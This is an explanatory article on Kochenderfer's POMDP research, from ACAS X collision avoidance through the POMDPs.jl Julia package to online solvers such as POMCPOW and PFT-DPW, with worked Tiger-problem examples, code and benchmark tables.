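# Mykel Kochenderfer's POMDP research and the POMDPs.jl software in Julia

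## Aircraft collision avoidance and planning from beliefs, to 2015

Mykel Kochenderfer is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University and directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which studies how machines should make decisions when they cannot fully observe their situation. He came to Stanford in 2013 from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. According to his Stanford biography, his early work there led to the programme behind the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). ACAS X warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it.

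Researchers usually model such decisions as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Much of SISL's research is about how to solve POMDPs, and its software package POMDPs.jl gives other groups a common way to write these problems down and compare solution methods. Kochenderfer came to the subject through work on aircraft, and the aircraft problem is still a good example of how the mathematics is used.

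### The last minute before a collision

An onboard collision avoidance system is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart, after airspace design and air traffic control. It acts mainly in the final minute before two aircraft would meet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review that Kochenderfer co-wrote, describes why avoiding a collision in that minute is difficult. The system cannot determine exactly where the other aircraft is, because transponders report altitude in rounded steps and estimates of bearing carry errors that persist from one reading to the next. It also cannot reliably predict what the other aircraft will do or how quickly its own pilot will react to an instruction. An overly cautious system issues needless alerts, which distract pilots and reduce their trust in it.

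The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry today, uses hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the mildest climb or descent instruction that gives enough separation. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk about eightfold when one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold when both carry it and both crews respond.

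The TCAS rules work poorly when people don't follow them. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb, and the other crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos argue that reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic did not allow it. They also report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk.

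### How ACAS X computes its advice

Lincoln Laboratory instead had a computer derive the rules from a model. Engineers specify how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each outcome would be, and an optimisation program works out the best advice for every situation. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) described this approach in a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*.

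The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent (the decision maker) always sees the true state.

For the versions of ACAS X that issue climb and descend instructions, the state has five variables: the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Using that time in place of the full horizontal geometry keeps the problem small enough to solve. The transition model gives the other aircraft random accelerations and the pilot a random response delay. The delay is included because earlier versions assumed that the pilot always responded in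 the same way, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that departures from such an assumption in flight can degrade safety. The reward function assigns a large penalty to a collision and much smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

Dynamic programming then solves the MDP backwards in time. Engineers first divide the continuous states into a grid. The computation starts at the moment of possible collision, with a large penalty for states in which the aircraft coincide and none for the rest, and then steps back one interval. For each earlier state and advisory, the transition model gives the probability of reaching each later state. The program averages the values of the later states, weighted by these probabilities, and subtracts the penalty for the advisory. The best result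 across advisories becomes the value of the earlier state, and the program steps back again.

Each value already accounts for everything that could follow, so the program never has to list the individual trajectories, which outnumber the particles in the universe. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues needed as many as 10 million states. The computation took about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

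Some of the resulting advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and still some way off, the best action can be to delay the alert, because it will soon be clearer which aircraft will pass above. TCAS does not delay its alerts in this way.

### From states to beliefs

The table gives the best action for a known state, but in flight the system has only noisy measurements. An MDP with this complication added is a POMDP. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, define it by seven items, (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ):

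- S, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.
- Z(o | a, s′) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as the same reward now.

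A sensible agent has to remember something about the past, but it need not store every action and observation. It can keep a belief: the probability of each state, given everything done and seen so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief b after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

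Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way. The robot starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot can infer from not seeing the goal that it is probably in square 4.

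If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the current state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP. Its reward is the average of R(s, a) under the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this does not reward an agent for wishful thinking, because beliefs computed from correct transition and observation models match the true probabilities, so the average is the reward the agent can expect. This is not guaranteed if the model is wrong.

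In the belief MDP, every action changes both the world and the agent's belief. The agent weighs the two effects together, so it doesn't need to label some actions as "looking" and others as "doing".

Planning from beliefs is difficult because even two states give a continuum of beliefs. Offline solvers compute a policy, which assigns an action to every belief, before the agent acts. Exact offline solvers represent the value of a belief by a set of linear functions. In the worst case, each further step of lookahead raises the size of that set to the power of the number of observations, then multiplies the result by the number of actions (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*). With three actions and two observations, the set can grow from 3 functions to 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million. Discarding useless functions helps, but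 Lauri and colleagues recommend exact methods only for problems of up to a few dozen states.

Online solvers plan only from the current belief, and they plan again after each action and belief update. The chapter *Online Belief State Planning* in Kochenderfer's 2022 textbook explains that this helps because the beliefs an agent can reach from its current one are usually a small part of all possible beliefs. However, online planning requires more computation at every step while the agent is running.

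### The Tiger problem

The tiger problem, a toy problem with three actions and two observations, has been used as a test in the field since 1994, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman published it in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it, and can open either door or listen. Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100, and opening the other has a reward of 10. After either door is opened, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game continues. The POMDPs.jl documentation page *Explicit POMDP Interface* uses these numbers with a discount factor of 0.95. The 1994 version used 0.75, according to the problem collection *POMDP Example Domains*.

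The agent initially believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one has an expected immediate reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. By Bayes' rule, its belief in "left" rises to (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. The right-hand door is now the safer one, but opening it still has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the belief rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

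This suggests the rule of listening until one side leads by two observations, then opening the other door. Solving the value equations for this rule gives a value of about 19.4 from the starting belief, and no change of action at any belief the agent can reach improves on the rule. Once the agent's belief reaches 0.97, the extra certainty from a third agreeing observation is worth less than the reward lost by listening again and delaying the choice.

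*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as how much more future reward an information-gathering action is expected to bring than the alternatives. In the Tiger problem, this value is about 46 at the starting belief and about −0.7 at a belief of 0.97.

### QMDP and the free wait

Tiger is small enough to solve exactly. For larger problems, QMDP gives an approximate solution and needs little computation. Katz and colleagues trace it to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). QMDP first solves the MDP as though the agent could see the state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It then averages these values under the current belief and picks the action with the highest average. In effect, QMDP accounts for uncertainty now but assumes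 that it will vanish after the next step.

An agent that could see the tiger would collect 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. Listening once and seeing the tiger from then on scores −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189 at any belief. Opening the safe door scores 200 and opening the tiger's door scores 90, so at belief 0.5 either door averages 145, and QMDP listens. The table compares QMDP's scores with the true values, where "open" means opening the door more likely to be safe.

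| Belief in the likelier side | QMDP: listen | QMDP: open | True value: listen | True value: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 189 | 145 | 19.4 | −26.6 |
| 0.85 | 189 | 183.5 | 21.4 | 11.9 |
| 0.97 | 189 | 196.7 | 24.4 | 25.1 |

The QMDP scores are far too high because they assume the state will become fully known, which never happens. They still lead to the best action in every row, so QMDP plays this version of Tiger perfectly.

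QMDP does so by luck, because listening happens to be the least penalized way to pass a step. What the agent would hear adds nothing to the score. If there were a fourth action, "wait", that had zero reward, left the tiger where it is and revealed nothing, QMDP would score it 0 + 0.95 × 200 = 190, one point more than listening at every belief. At a belief of 0.5, waiting would also beat opening a door, so the agent would wait. Since waiting doesn't change its belief, it would wait forever, for a total reward of zero. The true value of listening at that belief is about one point higher than that of waiting.

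*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the same criticism of a wider family of solvers built on MDP solutions, which it says have no implicit motivation to gain information. Its claim that they are unfit for the Tiger problem is too broad, because QMDP does well on the standard version. The paper uses a variant with different rewards and a listen action that is always accurate. The free wait shows the flaw more clearly.

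### QMDP in the cockpit

ACAS X uses QMDP. Its tracking software outputs a belief as a finite set of weighted sample states. The system averages the table's values over those samples and selects the advisory with the best average. The averaging accounts for uncertainty about the present state, while uncertainty about the future is already built into the table. Almost all the computation happens before the flight.

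Collision avoidance largely avoids the problem that Tiger poses for an approximation that places no value on information. New measurements arrive every second whichever advisory is in force, so the system rarely has to act just to gather information, and waiting brings fresh data, which it does not in Tiger. A related task is an exception because gathering information uses a limited resource. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, and the system must check a broadcast by interrogating the sender's transponder, which takes up room on a shared radio channel. Kochenderfer and others treated the timing of these checks as a separate POMDP in 2011.

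In 2012 simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. These were the developers' own results for a system still under development. ACAS X did worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories. The quality of its table, computed by dynamic programming, depended on the optimisation model, which had not explicitly included such approaches.

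ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, then went through flight trials. Katz and colleagues count 279 scripted encounters in two development tests. They also report a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States that led to changes in the alerting and tracking software. Collisions are too rare for trials of this size to measure the risk directly, so the safety case relies on simulation, including automated searches for likely failures. Regulators have since accepted ACAS X as an international standard, which gives manufacturers the logic as Julia code.

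## Why SISL chose Julia and how POMDPs.jl works

The ACAS X standard contains Julia code largely because of Robert Moss, who worked on the system at Lincoln Laboratory. MIT researchers announced Julia, a free programming language for scientific computing, in 2012. They were tired of writing a program in a convenient language and then rewriting it in a fast one, according to MIT News' *How an MIT research project became a global programming language*. Moss has used Julia since 2013 and led its use as the specification language for ACAS X, according to his speaker biography in JuliaCon's *Julia in Academia* (2025).

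### A specification that runs

Manufacturers write their own collision avoidance software from a published specification. The TCAS specification used pseudocode, an informal mix of English phrases and variable names that people can read but computers cannot run. Readers saw gaps in it, so its writers added state charts and explanatory notes. Moss (2015) called the process "costly and error prone" in *Using julia as a Specification Language for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance*.

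The ACAS X document pairs English explanations with Julia functions. A program builds it from the source files and adds data flow diagrams and links between functions. Because engineers can simulate encounters using the same code that manufacturers read, tests can expose mistakes in the specification before anyone builds equipment from it.

Speed mattered because this kind of testing requires a very large number of simulated encounters. Moss timed a million encounters on 512 processor cores. C++ took 23 minutes, precompiled Julia 34, and Julia run from source 36. Julia took about one and a half times as long as C++ but was still fast enough to test the whole system. Gjersvik (2019), in *A Parallel Simulation Approach to ACAS X Development*, found a larger gain from precompiling, with code running nearly twice as fast as from source. The difference may be because that test spread only 1,500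 simulations over many processors, so compilation took up a larger share of each processor's time.

Moss expected Julia to reduce manufacturers' costs and errors, but presented no measurements of either. The talk also listed the "shortcomings of a quickly evolving language" among the unresolved problems.

### The reasons given at Stanford

SISL's POMDPs.jl repository was created on 23 June 2015, six days before Moss's talk, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Kochenderfer had contributed to the talk, and he and three colleagues had already written a Julia program to search for likely failures of ACAS X.

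Egorov, Sunberg and colleagues (2017) explained the lab's reasons most fully two years later in *POMDPs.jl*, a paper on which Kochenderfer is the last author. They compared their package with APPL, AI-Toolbox and ZMDP, three existing POMDP tools written in C++. The tools ran fast, but the team found C++ slow to prototype in and difficult for new users. They also found the tools hard to extend because the source code had complicated hierarchies and was not modular. Julia offered quick prototyping and large-scale computation in one language. The paper includes no timings, so its case for speed rests on Julia's general capabilities.

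Kochenderfer gave a keynote at JuliaCon, the language's annual conference, in the same year. The announcement, *JuliaCon keynote II*, says much of SISL's research uses Julia. Anantharaman (2017), in *JuliaCon 2017 on the West Coast*, recalled a detailed talk about collision avoidance and the decision problems behind it. Neither source explains why SISL chose Julia.

Kochenderfer's own explanations for using Julia concern his textbooks, which print working Julia code where most textbooks print pseudocode. In a forum thread about the first, *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), a reader complained that published algorithms often leave out some small trick they need to work. Kochenderfer replied in the thread, *ANN: Algorithms for Optimization book draft*, that he had the same problem. He wrote that executable code lets the authors run unit tests to help ensure that it is correct, and that the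 printed code also generates the book's figures.

His next textbook, *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), written with Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, gives similar reasons. Its appendix *Julia* (2022) explains that the language is fast and high-level enough for compact, readable algorithms. The preface, which CommunityNews reposted in *Algorithms for Decision Making (free)*, adds that the book's implementations put interpretability ahead of efficiency and that industrial users may want other implementations. These are reasons for teaching in Julia, so the 2017 paper remains the best evidence of why SISL chose it for POMDP research.

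### One set of functions for many problems

POMDPs.jl is an interface, a list of types and functions with agreed meanings, and other packages supply the algorithms that solve problems. The 2017 version had 10 abstract types and 37 functions, but any one user needed only some of them. Someone solving an MDP, for example, could ignore the observation functions.

One of the functions is `transition(m, s, a)`, which returns the distribution of next states when the agent takes action `a` in state `s` of problem `m`. Someone defining a Tiger problem writes one version of `transition`, and someone defining a driving problem writes another. When a solver calls `transition`, Julia picks the version that fits the types of the arguments. This is called multiple dispatch because the choice can depend on every argument. In an example from the textbook appendix, `f` adds 10 to an integer and 3.1415 to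 a decimal number, so `f(1)` gives 11 and `f(1.0)` gives 4.1415.

People can therefore add new problems and solvers independently, without editing the central package. The call `solve(solver, problem)` works the same way, since Julia chooses which method to run based on the types of both arguments.

Looking up the right version every time could be slow, because a planner may call `transition` many thousands of times to pick one action. Julia avoids most of this delay through just-in-time compilation. When a solver first runs on Tiger, Julia compiles a copy of the solver's code for Tiger's types. If the compiler can infer those types, it chooses which version of `transition` to call before the loop begins. Compilation makes the first run slower. Code that leaves the types vague also runs more slowly, but the textbook uses such code to keep its listings shorter.

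### Problem, solver and experiment

Egorov and colleagues divide the work into three parts. The problem is the MDP or POMDP, the solver computes what to do, and the experiment runs the two together and records the reward.

Solvers in POMDPs.jl use three types, `Solver`, `Policy` and `Updater`. A `Solver` holds settings, such as how long to search, and the function `solve` uses it to produce a `Policy`. The function `action` takes the policy and the current belief and returns an action. After each action and observation, the function `update` uses the `Updater` to compute the new belief.

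With QMDP, for example, `solve` computes the value of each action in each state, and the policy stores these values as a small table. The `action` function then averages them under the current belief.

Offline and online solvers do most of their computation in different functions. SARSOP, a widely used offline solver, does nearly all of it in `solve` and little in `action`. POMCP, an online solver based on Monte Carlo tree search, only stores the problem in the policy during `solve` and does the whole search in `action`. An experiment can use the same code for both solvers, but a fair comparison of computing time has to count both functions.

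The package also uses "belief" more loosely than most of the literature. *Concepts and Architecture*, a page of its official documentation, applies the term to whatever information the agent bases its decision on. That may be a probability distribution, but it may also be a list of past actions and observations, a set of weighted samples, or the internal state of a neural network. This wider meaning lets one simulator test even agents that do not use Bayes' rule.

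### Tiger in code

In 2017, a user began by defining a new Julia type for the problem and then wrote functions for it one at a time. A later package, QuickPOMDPs, lets the user pass everything in a single call. Another, POMDPTools, supplies common parts such as probability distributions, belief updaters and simulators, and the POMDPs.jl README describes it as a "standard library". With both, the whole of Tiger fits in a few lines:

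```julia
using POMDPs, QuickPOMDPs, POMDPTools, QMDP

sides = ["left", "right"]
hear(side) = SparseCat(sides, side == "left" ? [0.85, 0.15] : [0.15, 0.85])

tiger = QuickPOMDP(
    states = sides,
    actions = [sides; "listen"],
    observations = sides,
    initialstate = Uniform(sides),
    discount = 0.95,
    transition  = (s, a) -> a in sides ? Uniform(sides) : Deterministic(s),
    observation = (s, a, sp) -> a == "listen" ? hear(sp) : Uniform(sides),
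    reward      = (s, a) -> a == "listen" ? -1.0 : a == s ? -100.0 : 10.0
)

policy = solve(QMDPSolver(), tiger)

for (b, a, o, r) in stepthrough(tiger, policy, "b,a,o,r", max_steps=10)
    println(a, "  ", o, "  ", r)
end
```

`SparseCat` is a distribution over a short list of values, and `sp` stands for s′, the next state. The `transition` line moves the tiger at random after either door opens and otherwise leaves it in place.

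The last three lines run an experiment. At each step, the simulator does the following:

1. It passes the current belief to the policy, which returns an action.
2. It draws the next state from `transition` and computes the reward.
3. It draws an observation from `observation`.
4. It passes the action and the observation to the updater, which returns the next belief.

The simulator tracks the true state, but the policy receives only the belief. The loop printed in the 2017 paper follows the same order, though it starts counting steps at 1 and so discounts even the first reward. With Tiger's discount factor, every total is 5% closer to zero than under the usual definition, but this doesn't change which policy scores best.

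A useful comparison of policies averages many runs, because a single run is weak evidence of how good a policy is. Over 10 steps of Tiger, for example, an agent that hears two agreeing observations before each opening listens seven times and opens three doors. Without discounting, it scores 23 if all three doors are safe and −87 if one hides the tiger.

A common interface makes such comparisons easy to set up. To add the free "wait" action described earlier, which makes QMDP wait forever and collect nothing, a user adds one name to the list of actions and gives it a reward of zero. If the user then loads the SARSOP package and replaces `QMDPSolver()` with `SARSOPSolver()`, the value should return to about 19.4, because SARSOP accounts for what the agent would learn by listening.

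### Why SARSOP needs more than a tree search

Users can define a problem in two ways. An explicit definition gives the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) and Z(o | a, s′), as the Tiger code does. A generative definition gives only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns one random next state, observation and reward, but not their probabilities. POMDPs.jl's *Defining POMDPs and MDPs* writes this as s′, o, r = G(s, a).

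SARSOP needs an explicit definition because of how it computes values. Like the exact solvers, it represents the value of a belief by a set of linear functions, but it builds them only around beliefs that the agent is likely to reach under good policies. Each function, α, has one number per state. To build a new one for action a at a chosen belief, SARSOP computes, for every state s,

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σₒ T(s′ | s, a) Z(o | a, s′) αₒ(s′)

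Here αₒ is the existing function with the highest value at the belief that would follow action a and observation o. SARSOP repeats this for each action and keeps the best result. The two sums run over every next state and every observation, so the solver needs complete lists of both, along with the probabilities as numbers. For Tiger, the sums have four terms per state and action. The reward in the formula also cannot depend on the next state, and according to POMDPs.jl's *API Documentation*, SARSOP can use only `reward(m, s, a)`. If a problem's reward does depend on the next state, the user must supply its average over the possible outcomes.

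A tree search needs much less. It starts from the current situation, tries an action, simulates what happens next and continues from there. After many such trials, it averages the rewards that followed each action. Likely outcomes turn up more often, so the averages reflect the probabilities even though the search is never given them. It also doesn't need a list of all the states. In the 2017 paper's comparison of requirements, SARSOP needs all six functions shown, but three of them do not apply to the package's basic tree search, which solves MDPs and so doesn't use observations.

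Generative definitions suit problems for which someone has already built a simulator, such as a large traffic model with no formula for its probabilities. Explicit definitions are more useful where they are possible, because a program can draw samples from known probabilities but can only estimate probabilities from samples. If the probabilities in an explicit definition do not add up to one, a solver may return a poor policy without an error message. POMDPs.jl's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* recommends running a built-in check for this first.

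Support for both forms was one of the main differences between POMDPs.jl and the C++ tools. AI-Toolbox and ZMDP accepted only probability tables. APPL required tables for SARSOP and a simulator for its continuous-state solver, so comparing the two solvers meant writing the problem twice. In POMDPs.jl, one explicit definition works with both kinds of solver.

### The solver list and the case against Julia

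The README listed 15 POMDP solvers in July 2024, with the maintainers' ratings of how dependable each was. Only QMDP had the top rating, for reliably computing a solution to every problem, although the list also marked it as suboptimal. Five solvers worked well on most problems, including two versions of SARSOP, one that wraps outside software and one written in Julia. Four might need difficult configuration. The other five had not been used recently, and the maintainers did not know whether they still worked. A newcomer thus had about 10 usable solvers, two of which could handle continuous states, actions and observations together.

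POMDPs.jl and POMDPTools have since reached version 1, according to a solver package's release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of CompressedBeliefMDPs.jl*. The Tiger code in the 2017 paper no longer runs as printed because it uses the keywords `immutable` and `type`, which Julia has dropped.

Some of the criticism of Julia comes from inside SISL. In *My Experience With Deep Learning Research in Julia* (JuliaCon, 2024), a doctoral student at the lab summed up about a year of computer vision research in the language. The student liked its flexibility, the ease of modifying other people's packages and the speed of custom low-level code, but reported missing models, difficulty collaborating, incorrect gradients and long compilation times. Compilation time and the shortage of collaborators who know Julia affect everyone, while missing models and incorrect gradients affect planners that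 use a neural network to guide the search. These two problems matter little to SARSOP or a plain tree search, which use no neural networks.

A Python package called `quickpomdps` partly addresses this complaint by letting users define and solve POMDPs from Python. It works best when the problem is a set of tables, which Julia can read once and then use at full speed. If the problem is a simulator written in Python, a tree search has to run that Python code at every simulated step and loses much of Julia's speed advantage. MIT News reports that one collision avoidance program ran about 50 times faster in Julia than in an earlier Python version, but this is less well documented than Moss's comparison with C++, because the article does not identify the program or describe the test.

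Kochenderfer's group also accommodates Python in its teaching. Stanford's course page *Julia* describes his class on decision making under uncertainty as "language agnostic", with Julia used for demonstrations. In *decisionmaking-code*, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray point readers to a Python translation of their textbook's algorithms but still recommend learning Julia's syntax. The newer course on validating safety-critical systems requires Julia for its programming assignments.

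Researchers who want to stay in Python can also use POMDPPlanners, a newer package of planning algorithms and test environments. It reached version 0.2.0 on 19 April 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for POMDPPlanners* (2026). POMDPs.jl has had a decade longer to attract solvers and users. Its repository had 633 GitHub stars in April 2024, and 28 packages depended on it, according to an Ecosyste.ms listing from about that time.

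Julia programmers outside Stanford are also interested in POMDPs. At JuliaCon 2026, a developer from JuliaHub, the company that Julia's creators founded, presented a package that connects physical simulations to MDPs, POMDPs and reinforcement learning. JuliaCon's *DecisionSystems.jl* (2026) gives a vehicle's brakes, a drug dosing schedule and a spacecraft's attitude controller as examples. The summary is evidence of demand for this kind of tool in Julia, but it does not mention POMDPs.jl, so it is not evidence that people still use SISL's package.

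## Online solvers for continuous observations, 2017 to 2026

In the Tiger problem, the agent can receive only two observations. Most real sensors return measurements, such as a distance, that can take any value in a range. The standard online solvers of the mid-2010s worked poorly on many problems with these continuous observations. Zachary Sunberg, then a doctoral student at Stanford, worked out why with Kochenderfer and designed two solvers that avoid this failure.

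### How POMCP fails

Many online solvers build on POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), the tree search that David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. Each node of its tree stands for a history of actions and observations that starts from the current belief. One simulation runs as follows:

1. POMCP draws a state at random from the current belief.
2. It picks the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N ÷ n). Q is the average total reward that has followed the action, N counts visits to the node, n counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for rarely tried actions, so the search keeps returning to them.
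3. The simulator returns a next state, an observation and a reward. POMCP follows the branch for that observation and stores the state in the node at its end.
4. If the observation has no branch yet, POMCP adds one and estimates the remaining reward with a rollout, a quick simulation under a simple default policy. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 from the new node.
5. POMCP adds the result to the averages along the path.

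The states stored in a node approximate the belief at that node. Suppose 1,000 simulations of Tiger begin by listening. About 500 of them reach the node for hearing the tiger on the left, and in about 425 of those the tiger really is on the left. That is 85%, the probability Bayes' rule gives, although POMCP never applies the rule.

When observations are continuous, the simulator almost never generates the same one twice. Every simulation therefore creates a new branch, and the tree never grows beyond its first layer. Each new node also holds only one state, so its belief assigns that state probability 1.

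In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), Sunberg and Kochenderfer first tried to fix the shallow tree with progressive widening, a technique from earlier work on MDPs. It allows a node at most kN^α branches after N visits. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, a node can have up to 20 branches after 100 visits and 40 after 400. Once a node reaches this limit, the search reuses an existing branch and can go deeper. Double progressive widening (DPW) limits both action and observation branches, and the resulting solver is called POMCP-DPW.

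### Why widening alone leads to QMDP

POMCP-DPW grows a deep tree, but each branch still holds only the state that created it, so every later visit continues from that state. From the second step on, the search treats the state as known, as QMDP does.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified POMCP-DPW converges to the QMDP value if the observation density is finite everywhere. Under this condition, two simulated observations coincide with probability zero, so each node below the root holds exactly one state. Each history therefore corresponds to a single state, and the search below the root is an ordinary MDP search. An existing theorem by Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud shows that such a search converges to the optimal MDP values. The root averages these values over the current belief, which gives the QMDP value.

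After n simulations to a maximum depth of d, the error is at most C ÷ n^(1/(10d − 7)) for some constant C, with a probability that quickly approaches one. More computing time therefore brings the solver closer to QMDP, not to the best policy. The guaranteed rate is very slow. At a depth of only two, halving the bound takes about 8,000 times as many simulations, so the theorem gives the limit but little information about a search that lasts one second.

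The theorem does not strictly cover ordinary POMCP-DPW, because the modified solver uses a different exploration formula and no rollouts, among other changes. The argument about single states still applies to POMCP-DPW. It also applies to DESPOT, a competing solver from 2013 that plans over a small, fixed set of random scenarios and guides its search with upper and lower bounds on the value.

### POMCPOW and PFT-DPW

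POMCPOW (POMCP with observation widening) lets several states share a branch and weights each one by how well it explains the branch's observation. At each node, it does the following:

1. It chooses an action a and simulates a next state s′ and an observation o.
2. If the node has room, o opens a new branch. If not, POMCPOW replaces o with an existing observation, favouring those that have come up more often.
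3. It adds s′ to the branch with weight Z(o | s, a, s′), the density of the branch's observation given the simulated states.
4. In a new branch, it runs a rollout from s′. In an old one, it draws a state from all the particles stored there, in proportion to their weights, and continues from that state.

Every visit adds a particle, so the beliefs that the search visits most often become the most detailed.

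The Light Dark problem shows what the weights do. An agent moves along a line of integers and must stop at 0, but its position sensor is accurate only near 10. At position s, the sensor's error has a standard deviation of |s − 10|. Suppose a branch has the observation 5 and holds particles at 4 and 7. The standard deviations are 6 and 3, and the normal density gives

- at 4: (1/6) × exp(−½ × (1/6)²) ≈ 0.164
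- at 7: (1/3) × exp(−½ × (2/3)²) ≈ 0.267

up to a factor that both share. Divided by their sum, the weights are about 0.38 and 0.62. The particle at 7 gets more weight even though 4 is closer to the reading, because readings taken at 4 are spread over a much wider range.

If state 4 had opened this branch, POMCP-DPW would treat that state as certain and plan to move four steps down, stop and collect the reward of 100. Stopping at the wrong place gives a reward of −100, so under the weighted belief the same plan has an expected final reward of about −24. The search can then find that visiting the light first is better.

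PFT-DPW (particle filter trees with double progressive widening) searches the belief MDP directly. Each node starts with a fixed number m of particles instead of a single state. To open a branch, the solver simulates one observation, moves all m particles forward and weights each by the density of that observation. Creating a node therefore takes about m times as much computation as simulating one step. The user must choose m in advance, and 20 worked well in all the problems Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried. Because PFT-DPW works with whole beliefs, it can also handle rewards that depend on the belief, such as a reward for reducing uncertainty.

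### The first benchmarks

Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave every solver one second of computation per step and ran 1,000 simulations of most problems. The table shows the mean rewards, with standard errors of at most 1.3. "Discretized" means the solver planned with observations sorted into bins, and a dash means no result.

| Solver | Laser Tag | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Van der Pol Tag | Multilane |
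|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | −10.3 | 56.1 | 69.2 | 29.3 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | −11.1 | 57.2 | 77.4 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| QMDP | −10.5 | −6.4 | 28.0 | – | – |
| POMCP-DPW | −10.6 | −7.3 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −8.9 | −6.8 | 26.8 | – | 36.0 |
| POMCP, discretized | −14.1 | 61.1 | 28.0 | 14.7 | – |
| DESPOT, discretized | – | 54.2 | 27.4 | 14.3 | – |

In Light Dark and Sub Hunt, POMCP-DPW and DESPOT score almost the same as QMDP, as the theorem suggests. In Light Dark, their agents head straight for 0 and never determine their position well enough to stop. In Sub Hunt, one submarine hunts another and can use active sonar, which detects the target at any range but alerts it and cuts the chance of a hit to 60%. POMCPOW and PFT-DPW use the sonar when detecting the target is worth alerting it, while the other solvers rarely use it.

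Discretized POMCP beat both new solvers in Light Dark, where each observation is a single number that is easy to sort into bins, though it worked only with some bin widths. In Sub Hunt, no bin width that Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried worked well. Each observation there has eight sonar readings, so ten bins per reading would give 100 million combinations.

DESPOT performed best on Multilane, the most realistic of the five problems. A car must make three lane changes within 1,000 metres without causing a dangerous situation. It can see the other vehicles but does not know how their drivers tend to behave. The car learns about the drivers by watching them, whatever it does, so QMDP's assumption does little harm, as in collision avoidance. A deep, well-directed search therefore helps more than detailed beliefs, and DESPOT's bounds and small set of scenarios make such a search possible. PFT-DPW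 did worst because it used its second of planning time to move particles. POMCP-DPW nearly matched POMCPOW, which suggests that weighted particles matter mainly when the agent must give up reward to gain information.

### A guarantee for particle beliefs

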